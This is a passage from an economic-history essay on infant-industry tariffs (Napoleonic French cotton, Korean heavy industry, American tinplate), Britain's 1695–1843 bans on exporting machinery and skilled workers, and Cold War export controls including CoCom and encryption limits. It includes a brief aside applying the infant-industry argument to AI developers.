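| First case, but the industry would have reached $9 without help after ten years | $95 million | $36 million | No |

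Mill's condition holds in every row because the factories' goods always end up cheaper than imports. With fast learning, the plan stops paying for itself once the discount rate reaches just under 8 percent. In the last row, the industry learns just as fast and costs just as much, but only five years of gains are due to the tariff.

Even a plan that passes both conditions may not need a tariff. If the later profits are large enough to repay the early losses, a company could borrow the money and go ahead without one. Economists therefore look for a reason why private investors will not fund the plan. Banks may refuse to lend to an unfamiliar business, or a pioneer may expect rivals to copy whatever it learns. Robert Baldwin, an American economist, argued in 1969 that a tariff does little to solve the copying problem. It raises the price that both the pioneer and the copiers can charge, so the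 pioneer still cannot recover what it spent on learning. A subsidy for learning would address the problem more directly without raising prices for buyers.

### Whether protected industries learn

Governments usually protect an industry because it asks them to, which makes the results hard to interpret. An industry that succeeds behind a tariff might have succeeded anyway, and one that fails might have failed because officials ran the policy badly. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2018) examines French cotton spinning during Napoleon's blockade of Britain, which protected the industry although nobody had designed it to help manufacturers. Hamilton and List had both wanted to protect the same industry in their own countries.

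In late 1806 Napoleon closed the ports of continental Europe to British goods. He meant to weaken Britain, and he disliked the cotton industry because it depended on imported fiber. Smugglers soon got around the ban, but much more easily in the south, where Britain held Gibraltar and Malta and where an uprising opened Spain to British trade in 1808. Northern France had been close to British suppliers but could now get their yarn only by long and expensive routes. French spinners had been far behind their British competitors. France had about 900 spinning jennies in 1790 and Britain about 18,000, and at the start of the blockade French machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as British yarn cost in London.

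In the 2015 version of the study, Juhász reconstructed trade routes from ship movements recorded in Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper. She then calculated how much the effective distance from London to each French department (an administrative district) had increased, counting a kilometer by sea as 0.15 kilometers by land because shipping was cheap. The average distance rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometers. Between 1803 and 1812, the number of mechanized spindles in the empire grew from 380,000 to about 1.4 million, mostly in the north, while some southern departments lost mills. The model predicts that a department at the 75th percentile of the increase in distance gained more capacity per person than one at the 25th, a difference about equal to the average department's capacity per person in 1812. Juhász found no such pattern in wool or leather, which Britain sold less of and whose technology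 had not changed.

Departments that gained spindles because of the blockade kept their lead. For each extra spindle the blockade had brought by 1812, a department had two or three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. Spinning firms in these departments also produced more per worker in 1840. The benefit to the wider regional economy faded sooner. Industrial value added per person was higher in 1860, but Juhász could not distinguish the effect in 1896 from zero. The long-run estimates are less secure than the wartime ones because the statistical link between the blockade and the later location of spindles is weaker than economists usually like.

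It is harder to say whether French cotton met Mill's condition, because protection continued after 1815. France banned British textiles until 1860 and then charged duties of 20 to 30 percent. Juhász compared French regions that were all behind the same national barrier, so her comparison holds, but it cannot show that the mills could have done without that protection. She points out that France was a net importer of cotton before the wars, but that cotton made up 7.5 percent of its exports by 1828. Pseudoerasmus replies that French spinners in the late 1850s produced about 40 percent as much per worker as British ones, and that French yarn and cloth cost about 25 percent more even though wages were over a third lower. Juhász answers that France would hardly have moved into factory production so early without the blockade. Both may be right, because the blockade started an industry that the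 long ban afterward may have helped to keep backward.

In 1973 President Park Chung-hee of South Korea began a drive to develop six chosen industries: steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. The United States had said that its Asian allies would have to defend themselves, North Korea was arming, and South Korea had no arms industry. Foreign lenders were doubtful, and in 1969 the World Bank had concluded that Korea had no comparative advantage in steel, meaning that it would do better to make other things and import steel. The drive ended soon after Park's assassination in 1979.

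In *Manufacturing Revolutions*, Lane (2025) compared the targeted industries with other Korean manufacturing from 1967 to 1986. The two groups had grown at similar rates before 1973. Afterwards, output grew by over 100 percent more in the targeted industries than in the others, and output per worker rose by over 15 percent more. The targeted industries also became 10 percentage points more likely to gain a comparative advantage in world markets, although much of that came after the drive had ended. Industries that bought Korean steel or machinery grew faster too. Lane found no sign that the drive had taken investment away from other manufacturing.

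Those figures support the idea that industries learn, but they are weak evidence for tariffs. The main tool was cheap credit, at interest rates about five percentage points below those on ordinary loans, along with tax breaks. Trade policy mostly let the targeted firms import their supplies duty-free, and protection of their own products does not seem to have risen much. The drive passed something like Mill's condition, but because Lane did not estimate what it cost Korea, we can't tell from this study whether it passed Bastable's.

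### Whether the gains repay the cost

The American tinplate industry comes closer to a full test. Tinplate, thin iron or steel sheet coated with tin, was used at the time for food cans, oil drums and roofs. A tariff act of 1864 appeared to set a duty of over 50 percent on it, but the Treasury secretary decided that a clerk had misplaced a comma and read the clause as setting a duty of 15 percent. Almost all the tinplate Americans used then came from Britain, mainly Wales. Three American firms started in the early 1870s, when prices were high, and all had closed by 1877.

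In 1890 Congressman William McKinley, later president, won a duty on imported tinplate of 2.2 cents a pound, or more than 70 percent of the price. The House approved it by 150 votes to 149. By 1896 American output matched imports, by 1899 it supplied nearly 90 percent of the market, and by about 1910 American tinplate was cheaper than British. Protectionists celebrated, and the tariff still has admirers. Woods and Wong (2025) report in *President McKinley implemented steep tariffs to protect industry. Did they work?* that President Trump speaks fondly of McKinley, who gets the credit for saving the industry.

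In *Did Late Nineteenth Century U.S. Tariffs Promote Infant Industries?* (1998), the Dartmouth economist Douglas Irwin used data from 1869 to 1913 to estimate when American tinplate production would be profitable, given the tariff, the size of the market, British producers' margins and the price of iron. Iron made up most of the cost of tinplate. American iron bars cost about 70 percent more than British ones for most of the 1880s, partly because of a separate tariff on iron, but the gap had shrunk to 20 percent or less by about 1900. Irwin estimated that the industry would have established itself about a decade later without the new tinplate duty, and that America could have made tinplate for most of the late nineteenth century if Congress had let in iron at the British price.

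Experience mattered little, since doubling past output cut costs by only about 2 percent, about as much as a 3 percent drop in the price of iron. American firms also learned from Welsh experience by hiring Welsh workers and buying Welsh machines. Irwin added up buyers' losses, producers' profits and the change in tariff revenue up to 1900, and found that the country had lost between $10 million and $30 million, depending on the discount rate and on what British tinplate would have cost without the duty. He treated this as a rough calculation, and it leaves out any benefit to other industries. Still, tinplate fits the last row of the table above, because the industry succeeded but would have developed without the tariff.

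The results of such studies can depend on how much producers in one country can learn from experience in another. In a 1994 simulation of the American steel rail industry, the economist Keith Head found that without a tariff the United States would have produced no steel rails until almost 1913. Head assumed that American producers could not learn from British experience. Irwin instead used data to test this for tinplate and found that they could. A tariff helps a newcomer much less if it can hire the leader's workers.

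A newcomer also needs to learn faster than the leader. In the 1980s Brazil reserved its small-computer market for local companies. Eduardo Luzio and Shane Greenstein (1995) found that Brazilian computers improved quickly but never caught up, because foreign ones were improving as well. The worked example above assumed a fixed world price of $10. If the best producers instead cut their costs every year, the same period of protection may never pay for itself.

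### How protection ends

Mill's condition requires someone to withdraw the protection, and governments have often failed to do it. By the time protection should end, the industry has owners and workers who would lose a great deal without it, while each buyer loses only a little if it continues. Critics among economists call these "senile" industries, which keep the privileges they received as infants. New England's cotton mills, after decades behind tariffs, still had higher costs than Lancashire's in 1904. List's cutoff would have allowed similarly lasting protection, since an industry that permanently needs a 20 percent duty meets his standard but fails Mill's.

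Where protection ended cleanly, it was mostly because of outside events, such as Napoleon's defeat and Park's death. Nobody had to vote to withdraw a benefit from the industry receiving it, which limits what a government can learn from these episodes about its own ability to end protection.

Tinplate is a partial exception. The Senate added an unusual clause that would make imports duty-free in October 1897 unless American output in some year had reached a third of the amount imported. The industry disliked the clause but accepted it because its political position was weak. There were almost no American tinplate makers, and the buyers, including Standard Oil and the canning companies, had organized against the duty. Pressure from those buyers probably did more than economic theory to produce the clause. The clause was also easy to satisfy, because it set a target for output, which a high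 enough tariff can always produce, and had no requirement for cost or price. Congress could have repealed it at any time.

Korea's government demanded more, and wanted heavy industry to supply half of the country's exports by 1980. Officials also vetted Korean firms' contracts to buy foreign technology. According to Choi and Shim, they judged these by expected economic gains, export prospects and benefits to the rest of the economy. Exports are a harder test than output because foreign customers can buy from someone else. The economist Alice Amsden argued in *Asia's Next Giant* (1989) that this discipline set Korea apart from countries that protected firms without asking for anything in return. The test is imperfect because subsidies can also raise exports. Korea's government could also be strict partly because it was a dictatorship facing a military threat, conditions few countries would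 want to copy.

### Whether tariffs made countries rich

The best-known modern defense of such policies is *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002) by Ha-Joon Chang, then an economist at Cambridge. The title comes from List, who accused Britain of climbing to the top with the help of protection and then recommending free trade to everyone below. Chang argued that Britain, the United States and most other rich countries had used tariffs and subsidies while catching up, and were now using the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and trade agreements to discourage poor countries from doing the same. He added that developing countries had grown faster between 1960 and 1980, when many of them protected their industries, than in the two decades after they opened up.

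Most historians agree that the United States had high tariffs in the nineteenth century, but they disagree about whether the tariffs caused its growth. In a review of Chang's book, Irwin objected that Chang had looked only at countries that became rich, and could not learn anything about cause without also checking whether countries that stayed poor had used the same policies, perhaps more heavily. *Testing the infant-industry argument* (Smith 2018), an interview with Juhász, reports the same difficulty for recent decades, when industrial policy accompanied rapid growth in South Korea and Taiwan but stagnation in Latin America.

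Irwin had already questioned the American case in *Tariffs and Growth in Late Nineteenth Century America* (2000), which found that the country grew mainly because its population and capital stock expanded, and less because it became more productive. Productivity rose fastest in sectors such as utilities and services, which do not compete with imports. Tariffs may have slowed investment by making imported machinery more expensive. This evidence concerns the whole economy, so particular industries may still have gained. Richard Harris, Ian Keay and Frank Lewis (2015) found that Canadian industries that received more protection under the tariff of 1879 grew faster and became more productive.

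The British example is even weaker evidence for infant-industry tariffs. In 1721 Parliament banned most printed cottons to protect makers of wool and silk. Some historians credit the ban with creating the British cotton industry by shutting out Indian cloth, but it covered British-made prints too. Pseudoerasmus, in *The Calico Acts*, calls it plausible, though unproven, that the law delayed the mechanization of cotton by decades.

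Williamson (2003), in *Was It Stolper-Samuelson, Infant Industry or Something Else?*, examined tariffs around the world from 1789 to 1938 and found that the infant-industry motive was "pretty much irrelevant" until the twentieth century. Governments mostly needed revenue or were responding to their trading partners' tariffs. If so, the high tariffs in the countries Chang studied were seldom the deliberate infant-industry policy he recommends, although a tariff adopted for revenue can still shelter an industry.

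Chang's charge of hypocrisy is better supported than his claims about growth. Rich countries did use policies that they later advised others to avoid. This is a reason to distrust a leader's advice when the leader would profit from it, but the advice may still be right.

### Leaders and followers

Both sides of the dispute are discussing countries that are behind. List thought that a nation at the top should return gradually to free trade, because competition would keep its manufacturers from growing lazy. Juhász told Smith that infant-industry arguments "really only work for countries not at the technology frontier". Her example was American steel, where it is hard to claim that companies have trouble competing because they never had the chance to learn. She also warned against using her results to defend protection today, even in countries that are behind, because multinational companies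 now move people and technology much more easily than anyone could in 1806.

The gains on the left-hand side of the formula come from closing a gap in know-how. A leader has no such gap, so protecting it brings the costs without those gains. This is true even if the leader is young. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, but both sell some of the strongest models in the world, so their industry is not an infant in the sense that Mill and Bastable meant.

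A country can lead in one product and lag in another. According to the House committees, American open-weight models trail Chinese ones, so an American developer of open models could try the infant-industry argument. It would have to explain what American engineers still need to learn when the country's closed models are ahead. European developers have an easier case. *Revisiting Friedrich List in a time of crisis* (Csontos and Drdlová, 2026) applies List's ideas to a Europe that is behind both the United States and China in technology. China is behind in advanced chips, and American export controls may be sheltering its chipmakers much as the blockade sheltered French spinners. A later section on computing power examines this possibility.

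Leading countries can still defend restrictions on other grounds, such as that a rival's product is dangerous, that copying destroys the reward for invention, or that a hostile state would turn the technology into weapons. Korea's industrial drive had a military purpose, which would have been just as strong if its steel industry had been the best in the world. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and the fact that the leading country's companies would earn more behind a barrier doesn't support any of them.

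## Britain's ban on exporting machines and skilled workers

Britain was the leader that Hamilton and List wanted their countries to catch. It taxed or banned foreign cloth, and it also tried to keep foreigners from making cloth as cheaply. For more than a century, Parliament banned the export of many kinds of machines and made it a crime to recruit skilled workers for jobs abroad. The laws' defenders in Parliament said they wanted British manufacturers to keep the trade. They did not argue that a spinning machine was dangerous or that an enemy's army could use one, so the laws are an example of protection that its supporters openly defended on commercial grounds.

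### The laws

*British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy 1973) counts ten major laws passed between 1695 and 1799. The first dealt with stocking frames, which were knitting machines. William Gladstone, then President of the Board of Trade, the minister responsible for commerce, read its preamble to the House of Commons in 1843 (Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates). According to the preamble, exported frames had let foreigners make goods that only England had made before, "much to the detriment of the manufacturers of this country".

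A 1718 law restricted the recruitment and emigration of skilled workers, with penalties published in the Gazette, the government's official newspaper. Anyone who recruited a British craftsman in wool, metal, watchmaking or certain other trades to work abroad faced a fine of up to £100 and three months in prison. A craftsman already abroad who ignored an official warning to come home within six months lost his property in Britain, his right to inherit and his status as a subject. On one witness's oath, a magistrate could jail a worker who seemed to be preparing to leave, unless the worker gave security.

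In 1749 Parliament extended the ban on recruiting to every branch of manufacturing. It raised the fine to £500 for each worker, roughly ten years' wages for a skilled craftsman, and offenders also faced a year in prison. Both penalties doubled for a second offense. The same law banned exporting tools for making woolen and silk cloth. An exporter forfeited the tools and paid £200, and a captain who knowingly carried them paid £100.

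Laws of 1774 and 1781 extended the ban to the tools and machines of the cotton and linen industries, which inventors were then transforming. A 1782 law covered textile printing equipment and workers. Parliament added the metal trades in 1785 and 1786, along with equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather. In 1799 it made recruiting coal miners a crime too.

In 1775 and again in 1786, British lawmakers exempted some kinds of cards, the wire brushes that straighten fibers before spinning, from the export ban to reduce unemployment. Pennsylvania was luring British craftsmen at the time, but in 1788 it passed its own two-year export ban. Pennsylvania too exempted cards, because Philadelphia made enough of them to sell across the continent.

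### Two industries with opposite interests

Textile manufacturers wanted to keep foreign competitors from getting the machines they used, while machine makers wanted more customers. Both groups organized. In 1824 the master spinners of Renfrewshire in Scotland met and appointed a mill owner, James Dunlop, to speak for them before Parliament's Select Committee on Artizans and Machinery.

On 5 May 1826 Joseph Hume, a Scottish MP who campaigned for free trade, presented two petitions, one from Manchester's machine makers and one from their workmen. Hansard records that the law stopped the petitioners from filling foreign orders worth £20,000 while workmen around them were going hungry. Foreigners had come to Manchester to hire those workmen, and had said they would stop if Britain allowed machines to be exported. The petitioners had reason to exaggerate, but the foreigners' offer makes sense,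 because an employer who can buy a machine has less need to recruit the person who builds it.

In 1841 Mark Philips, an MP for Manchester, reviewed the manufacturers' case for the ban in a speech recorded in Hansard. The manufacturers had feared that foreign orders would raise the price of machines at home. That was a reasonable worry in the boom of 1825, when machine makers were 18 months behind with their orders. They also pointed to Scotland, which had bought its first cotton-spinning machinery from Lancashire and soon learned to build its own. They expected the rest of Europe to do the same if it could import British machines. By 1841 France, Belgium, Switzerland and several German states had large machine works anyway.

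Charles Hindley, a mill owner and MP for Ashton-under-Lyne, argued that the machinery for a large cotton mill might cost £60,000, and that the mill would generate about the same sum every year in wages and profits. Selling the machinery abroad would therefore bring in £60,000 once but lose Britain £60,000 a year. The comparison works only if the foreign mill could not open without British machines and all of its cloth replaced British cloth.

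William Huskisson, who ran the Board of Trade in the 1820s, thought the textile manufacturers greatly overstated the danger. But he told the Commons in 1825, according to Hansard, that it would be improper to press a law against the feelings of those whose interests it might affect. In practice this gave them a veto, although the machine makers also had interests at stake.

The mathematician Babbage, in *On the economy of machinery and manufactures* (1832), argued that the ban sacrificed the makers of machinery for an imagined benefit to its users. He reasoned that a maker with a new design would offer it first to his nearest and best customers. By the time a foreign mill had the machine working, its British rivals would have recovered much of the machine's cost and could cut their prices. Babbage also quoted a witness who thought that a cotton manufacturer who had left Manchester seven years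 earlier could no longer compete with those who had stayed, because they had kept learning. If so, a foreigner who obtained a British machine would still have lagged behind British manufacturers.

### Workers who left

A skilled worker who wanted to leave Britain had to swear a false oath at the customs house. Huskisson told the Commons in 1824 that the law had led to nothing but perjury. Jeremy (1977) notes in *Damming the Flood* that few cases of these false oaths are documented. In one, a cutler named Samuel Mearbeck reached Boston with his tools and told the American customs officers that whoever imposes an oath is responsible for it.

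French manufacturers and their agents came to England, visited workshops and offered high wages. Once the workers were in France, contracts, debts and a system of police passports kept them there. Some employers sent trusted workers back to England to fetch the latest machines and recruit more workers.

British law was meant to keep skilled workers in the country, but it also discouraged those who had left from returning. The 1824 committee, whose resolutions are in Hansard, found that many craftsmen stayed abroad because they wrongly believed they would be punished for having left. Huskisson knew of French factories whose owners and workers were British, and thought that without the law many of them would have returned when trade was bad.

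Customs officers could not stop people from leaving Britain with machine designs in their memory. Samuel Slater had trained in a Derbyshire mill that used Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning machines. According to Jeremy, he decided to emigrate after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had paid a premium to a builder of textile machinery. He sailed in 1789, and by the end of 1790 he and local craftsmen had built a working set of Arkwright machines in Rhode Island without British drawings. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, learned the design of the power loom on a visit to Britain in 1810 and 1811. He and a mechanic, Paul Moody, had a working loom in Massachusetts by 1814.

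### Machines in pieces

By 1841 smuggling machinery was an ordinary business with known prices. The machine makers' committee reported that smugglers charged 40 to 50 percent of the value for bulky machines, 10 to 25 percent for small ones and about 25 percent for the contents of a whole cotton mill. An MP knew of a company at Cambrai, in northern France, that delivered any British machine to the Continent for an extra 25 percent. The machine makers wanted repeal and so had reason to make the law look hopeless, but the MP's figure matches theirs for a whole mill. At 25 percent, smugglers would have lost money if more than about one shipment in four had been seized, even if they had no other expenses.

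Some exporters used false labels. One man shipped 500 spiral cutters, which trimmed the surface of woolen cloth, as "chaff cutters", a farm tool. Others sent machines in separate parts, none of which the law clearly banned. Lord Dalhousie, Gladstone's deputy, told the House of Lords that one witness said he could export Edinburgh Castle this way (Hansard). When officers seized parts, they had to sell them. Almost nobody except the original owner wanted an incomplete machine, so he bought the parts back cheaply and shipped them again.

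Foreign governments helped smugglers evade the ban. Hume said in 1825 that France charged a 35 percent duty on machines that had left Britain legally, but readily admitted machines that importers swore had been smuggled.

### Drawings, models or the whole machine

The committees of 1824 and 1825 heard conflicting views on what a foreigner needed to copy a machine. Henry Maudslay, London's leading engineer, and others from the capital thought the French could work from drawings in encyclopedias. Manufacturers from Manchester, Glasgow and Norfolk replied that copying required a full-size "pattern machine", and that even a model was not enough. William Fairbairn, a Manchester millwright, took a middle position, saying that the French had English machines but "they have failed in setting them to work".

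If drawings were enough to copy a machine, the ban was pointless, but if copying required a full-size machine, customs officers at least had something large to look for. Each side's opinion suited its business, since London engineers sold machines and most of the manufacturers used them. Jeremy offers another explanation, that the witnesses knew different trades. The London engineers had built little textile machinery, and Maudslay had developed precision tools that let his workshop reproduce a part accurately from a drawing, which foreigners without those tools could not do.

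Earlier events favor the manufacturers, but the answer to the dispute depended on whether a country already had people who understood the machines. In 1783 someone sent a spinning mule, an advanced spinning machine, from England to Philadelphia, and nobody there could put it together. Slater succeeded a few years later without a machine to copy because he knew how one worked. Jeremy, in *The Invention and Diffusion of New Technology in the Global Cotton Industry*, found that the spread of cotton technology between Britain, France and the United States depended heavily on migrant craftsmen. Once a country had people with this knowledge, drawings and models could convey later improvements, and Jeremy thinks this stage had begun by the 1820s. A French workshop with English foremen might therefore have been able to use a design in 1825 that was useless in Philadelphia in 1783.

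### Licenses and tools

The 1825 committee thought machinery should in principle be as free to export as other goods. But because many manufacturers objected, it recommended that the Privy Council, a body of royal advisers acting here through the Board of Trade, continue to permit exports that seemed unlikely to hurt British trade. Huskisson had already allowed a few, using a discretion he admitted was "perhaps not strictly legal".

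Huskisson's rule for these export licenses was to allow bulky machines that contained a lot of raw material and refuse modern ones whose value lay in their ingenuity. Officials were poor judges of ingenuity, and James Emerson Tennent, the MP for Belfast, had heard that in practice they approved any machine driven by a screw an inch and a half thick.

Tools were a larger gap in the ban because many could be exported without a license. By the 1830s the word covered lathes and planing machines that made parts for other machines. Tennent described one "tool" that made textile cards by cutting wire, bending it and setting it in leather 300 times a minute. He complained that Britain let its competitors have the tools but refused to sell them what those tools made. Legal exports of machinery of all kinds rose from about £60,000 in 1831 to £387,000 in 1840, and one machine maker estimated that Britain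 exported enough tools each year to equip eight or ten of its largest works.

Gladstone objected to licensing. He thought it wrong in principle for Parliament to restrict a trade and leave officials to decide who had to obey the restriction. He did not accuse the Board of Trade of favoritism, but some exporters thought permission so hard to get that they appointed a well-placed friend to handle the request.

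### Repeal

In February 1824 Hume asked the Commons for a committee on the laws that kept craftsmen in the country, the laws that kept machines in, and the laws that banned trade unions. His main argument about workers in Hansard was fairness. A rich man could move to France and spend his whole fortune there, but a poor man, whose only property was his skill, could not take it to the best market. Hume also pointed out that a foreigner could buy a copy of any patent, which had to describe the invention clearly enough for another machinist to understand, and then build the invention at home with English workmen.

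Huskisson replied for the government and agreed with much of this. He said that those who wanted to keep such laws had to prove them necessary for the interest of the whole community, not the convenience of one group. The committee concluded that the laws on craftsmen were unjust and close to impossible to enforce, and Parliament repealed them the same year.

The machinery ban lasted 19 years longer than the ban on skilled workers leaving. Huskisson warned in 1824 that it would be harder to defend once workers could leave, since they had invented most of the machines, but he did not act because manufacturers were alarmed. Hume planned a repeal bill in 1826 and dropped it at Huskisson's request. In 1841 a new committee recommended complete repeal by six votes to five. The government fell soon afterwards, and its successor began by licensing exports of cotton and woolen machinery more freely.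 The flax spinners objected as a body, unlike the cotton and woolen manufacturers, and Gladstone left flax machinery out until August 1843, when he proposed allowing all machinery to be exported.

His speech included an estimate of how much the ban hurt foreign manufacturers. Foreign machines as good as British ones cost 20 to 30 percent more. But a foreigner who bought a British machine would pay about 10 percent for carriage and 10 to 15 percent in import duty, so free export would save him only 5 to 10 percent. Some opponents of export had themselves calculated that machinery accounted for no more than 5 percent of the value of the cloth. The ban therefore added to the foreign manufacturer's costs

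5% × (5% to 10%) = 0.25% to 0.5%

Britain was raising its rivals' costs, in Salop and Scheffman's phrase, but by half a percent at most. This estimate is for the 1840s and leaves out the newest machines, which could do work that older ones could not. Gladstone thought that foreigners had paid about 50 percent extra for machines when they depended on smugglers, which by the same method comes to 2.5 percent of the value of their cloth.

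Hindley moved for another inquiry. He accepted free trade in principle but wanted Parliament to repeal the Corn Laws first, the duties that kept bread expensive, so that British manufacturers could compete on equal terms. The Commons rejected his motion by 96 votes to 18. In the next day's debate, also in Hansard, Colonel Sibthorp called the bill a dangerous step towards the free trade he hated.

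Lord Stanhope, who led the opposition in the Lords, found a weak point in the government's case. Ministers argued that repeal would change little because machines were leaving anyway, but also that it would bring British machine makers a great deal of new business. Both claims can be partly true, because a smuggler's 25 percent charge would deter some customers but not others. Still, the less repeal changed, the less new business it could bring. After losing, Stanhope entered a written protest in which he called superior machinery "an advantage which this country ought to retain for its own manufactures".

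### What the ban achieved

The ban probably delayed foreign manufacturers at first, though nobody can say by how long. Arkwright patented his spinning machine in 1769, and America had no successful copy until Slater's in 1790. But a war, a shortage of mechanics and cheap British yarn, which made local spinning unattractive, also contributed to that gap. So did secrecy, which Jeremy considers the greatest barrier to the spread of the technology. Many mill owners built high walls and turned strangers away, and workers had their own reasons not to teach foreigners. Factories would have kept secrets without any law.

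French cotton spinning grew during Napoleon's blockade while both British bans were in force, so French mills could evidently get enough machines and mechanics when yarn prices made it worthwhile. The bans also cannot explain much of the mills' lag behind Britain, because it continued after repeal.

The ban mainly hurt British machine makers. In 1843 Lancashire firms told Gladstone that repeal would bring them orders worth at least £300,000, compared with less than a tenth of that under the ban. This was a lobby's forecast, but other evidence also suggests that the ban lost them sales. Belgian exports of machinery rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, a year of heavy speculation, and averaged £146,000 over the five years before repeal. When Britain relaxed the rules for some machines, Belgian makers complained that British ones were displacing theirs, and a visitor reported that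 Zurich had given up making cotton machinery. Britain's own ban had protected these foreign workshops from their strongest competitor, as a tariff would have done.

The most quoted example of this effect concerned the copper sheets that shipbuilders used to protect wooden hulls from shipworm and weed. Pascoe Grenfell, an MP whose firm dealt in copper, supported the petition of 1826 by recalling that the government had refused to let copper sheathing go to France at the end of the American war. The French set up their own works, and the one at Rouen had become one of Britain's most formidable rivals. Grenfell had an interest in free exports, and the timing does not prove that the refusal led the French to set up their works, because a navy that had just fought Britain had good reason to want its own supply anyway. Copper sheathing also had an obvious military use, so the refusal may have had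 a national-security reason that the textile laws lacked.

Nobody recorded how much machinery left Britain illegally. One MP guessed in 1843 that smugglers had carried out twice as much in the past year as the £500,000 that went through customs. Historians also cannot separate the effects of the two bans, because they have no otherwise identical country with only one ban for comparison. Britain's enforcement was also unusually weak. The blog post *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution* points out that the British state then could not reliably catch smugglers, and that a spinning jenny was simple to make, while the equipment used to make today's chips has thousands of specialized parts.

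The textile manufacturers' fear eventually came true. After repeal, British firms such as Platt Brothers of Oldham equipped cotton mills around the world, including many in Japan. In the 1930s, ninety years after repeal, Japan overtook Britain as an exporter of cotton cloth. But a British ban would have had little effect on Japan unless American and Swiss machine makers had also stopped selling there.

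## Export controls on encryption, computers and nuclear fuel technology

Britain's ban on exporting machines and skilled workers openly served its manufacturers. The stated purpose of the export controls that the United States and its allies adopted after the Second World War was to keep Western technology out of the Soviet armed forces. Historians can check this national-security rationale against what the targeted countries managed to obtain. Commercial interests were also involved, but they were divided. American software and computer companies lost sales and lobbied for looser rules, while companies that already enriched uranium stood to gain from a ban on newcomers.

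### How the Cold War system worked

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members and had fifteen by 1953, including Japan and most of NATO. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes CoCom as having no founding treaty and no power to punish anyone. Its members agreed on three lists, covering weapons, nuclear items, and industrial goods with military uses, such as jet engines and computers. Each government enforced the lists through its own licensing laws. A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item to a Communist country applied to its own government, which then needed the consent of every other member.

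At first the United States could use aid to put pressure on its allies. In 1949 it gave Western Europe $6.3 billion, about three and a half times the value of Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and fell to 118 by July 1958 as tensions eased and the Europeans pressed for more trade.

Because exceptions needed unanimous consent, any member could block a competitor's sale. Smaller governments often asked their own companies to help assess applications from foreign rivals. The United States filed about half of the exception requests in the 1970s, and many people abroad suspected it of trying to reach Communist markets first. An expert panel looked for evidence of this in Europe and Asia and found none, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control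 System* (1987). The panel worried more that removing an item from the list also needed unanimity, so one country could keep a control that the others no longer believed in and might stop enforcing. The panel suggested that some less sensitive items drop off the list automatically unless members justified controlling them again.

The National Academies panel report *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* drew its evidence on effectiveness partly from Soviet documents obtained by French intelligence. The Soviets estimated that 70 percent of the Western items they sought and acquired were under some form of control. But they met only about a third of their requirements each year, and intelligence sources thought they paid at least twice the market price for what they got illegally. The panel concluded that the system "inhibits and raises the cost but rarely foils completely"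 a well-financed effort. Nobody knew how much the resulting delays had slowed Soviet weapons development.

In 1985 experts in a Pentagon-sponsored study tried to put a value on the delays. They picked 79 cases of advanced technology, mostly rejected applications to export to the Soviet bloc, and estimated that approving them would have saved the Soviets $6.6 billion to $13.3 billion over 13 years and cost the West slightly more to counter. The National Academies panel gave these figures little weight because the study had not examined whether the Soviets could get the technology elsewhere and the Pentagon did not supply the supporting data.

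The panel commissioned Finan's *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, which estimated that the controls cost the American economy $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. Lost sales to Communist countries accounted for only $1.4 billion of this, while lost sales to Western customers accounted for $5.9 billion. By value, 94 percent of licensed sales were of goods below the highest level of military importance, and Finan expected controls on these goods to have the smallest security benefits. Richard Perle, whose Pentagon office oversaw the controls, denounced the panel's report, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*. The panel was hardly hostile to the military, since a former Air Force chief of staff led it and it wanted to keep controls on the most critical technology.

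### Foreign availability in American law

*Foreign availability*, meaning whether people can get the restricted item from a source the rule does not reach, is also a legal standard in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, still in the federal regulations in May 2026, sets four conditions:

- The destination country makes the item itself or can obtain it from a third country.
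- The source is outside American jurisdiction.
- The foreign item is of comparable quality, judged by its function, performance, service life and similar features.
- There is enough of it to make the American control ineffective. For a country such as China, that means enough to meet its military needs.

An exporter can submit evidence, such as a foreign manufacturer's catalog, and the Secretary of Commerce then has four months to decide. If the item meets all four conditions, the government must lift the national-security control or approve the license, unless it has a foreign-policy reason to refuse. The president can override the finding on national-security grounds, but must then negotiate with the foreign suppliers' countries.

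This standard protects exporters from controls that only move sales to a foreign competitor. But it measures supply at the time of the claim, so it does not account for the possibility that a control will encourage foreign companies to start making the item. It also excludes commercial encryption, the product for which American exporters had perhaps the best evidence of foreign supply.

### Encryption

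Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, and a 128-bit key has far too many to search by trial and error.

The US government treated encryption as a munition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* (2001), the State Department generally allowed commercial exports with 40-bit keys, although some banks and foreign subsidiaries of American companies could get 56-bit keys. Officials argued that strong encryption would hide the communications of hostile governments and criminals, and that the United States should not help it spread even if foreigners sold it too. Koops's *Crypto Law Survey* (2005) records that CoCom freed mass-market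 encryption software from its controls in 1991, while the United States kept its own limits.

By the mid-1990s, the encryption keys permitted for export were too weak to protect honest users. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used borrowed computer time to break a 40-bit message from the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days.

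Foreign companies sold encryption products that American companies could not export. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997, and found that at least 167 used strong encryption. They judged foreign and American products to be similar in average quality. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey. The count also does not show how many people bought the products.

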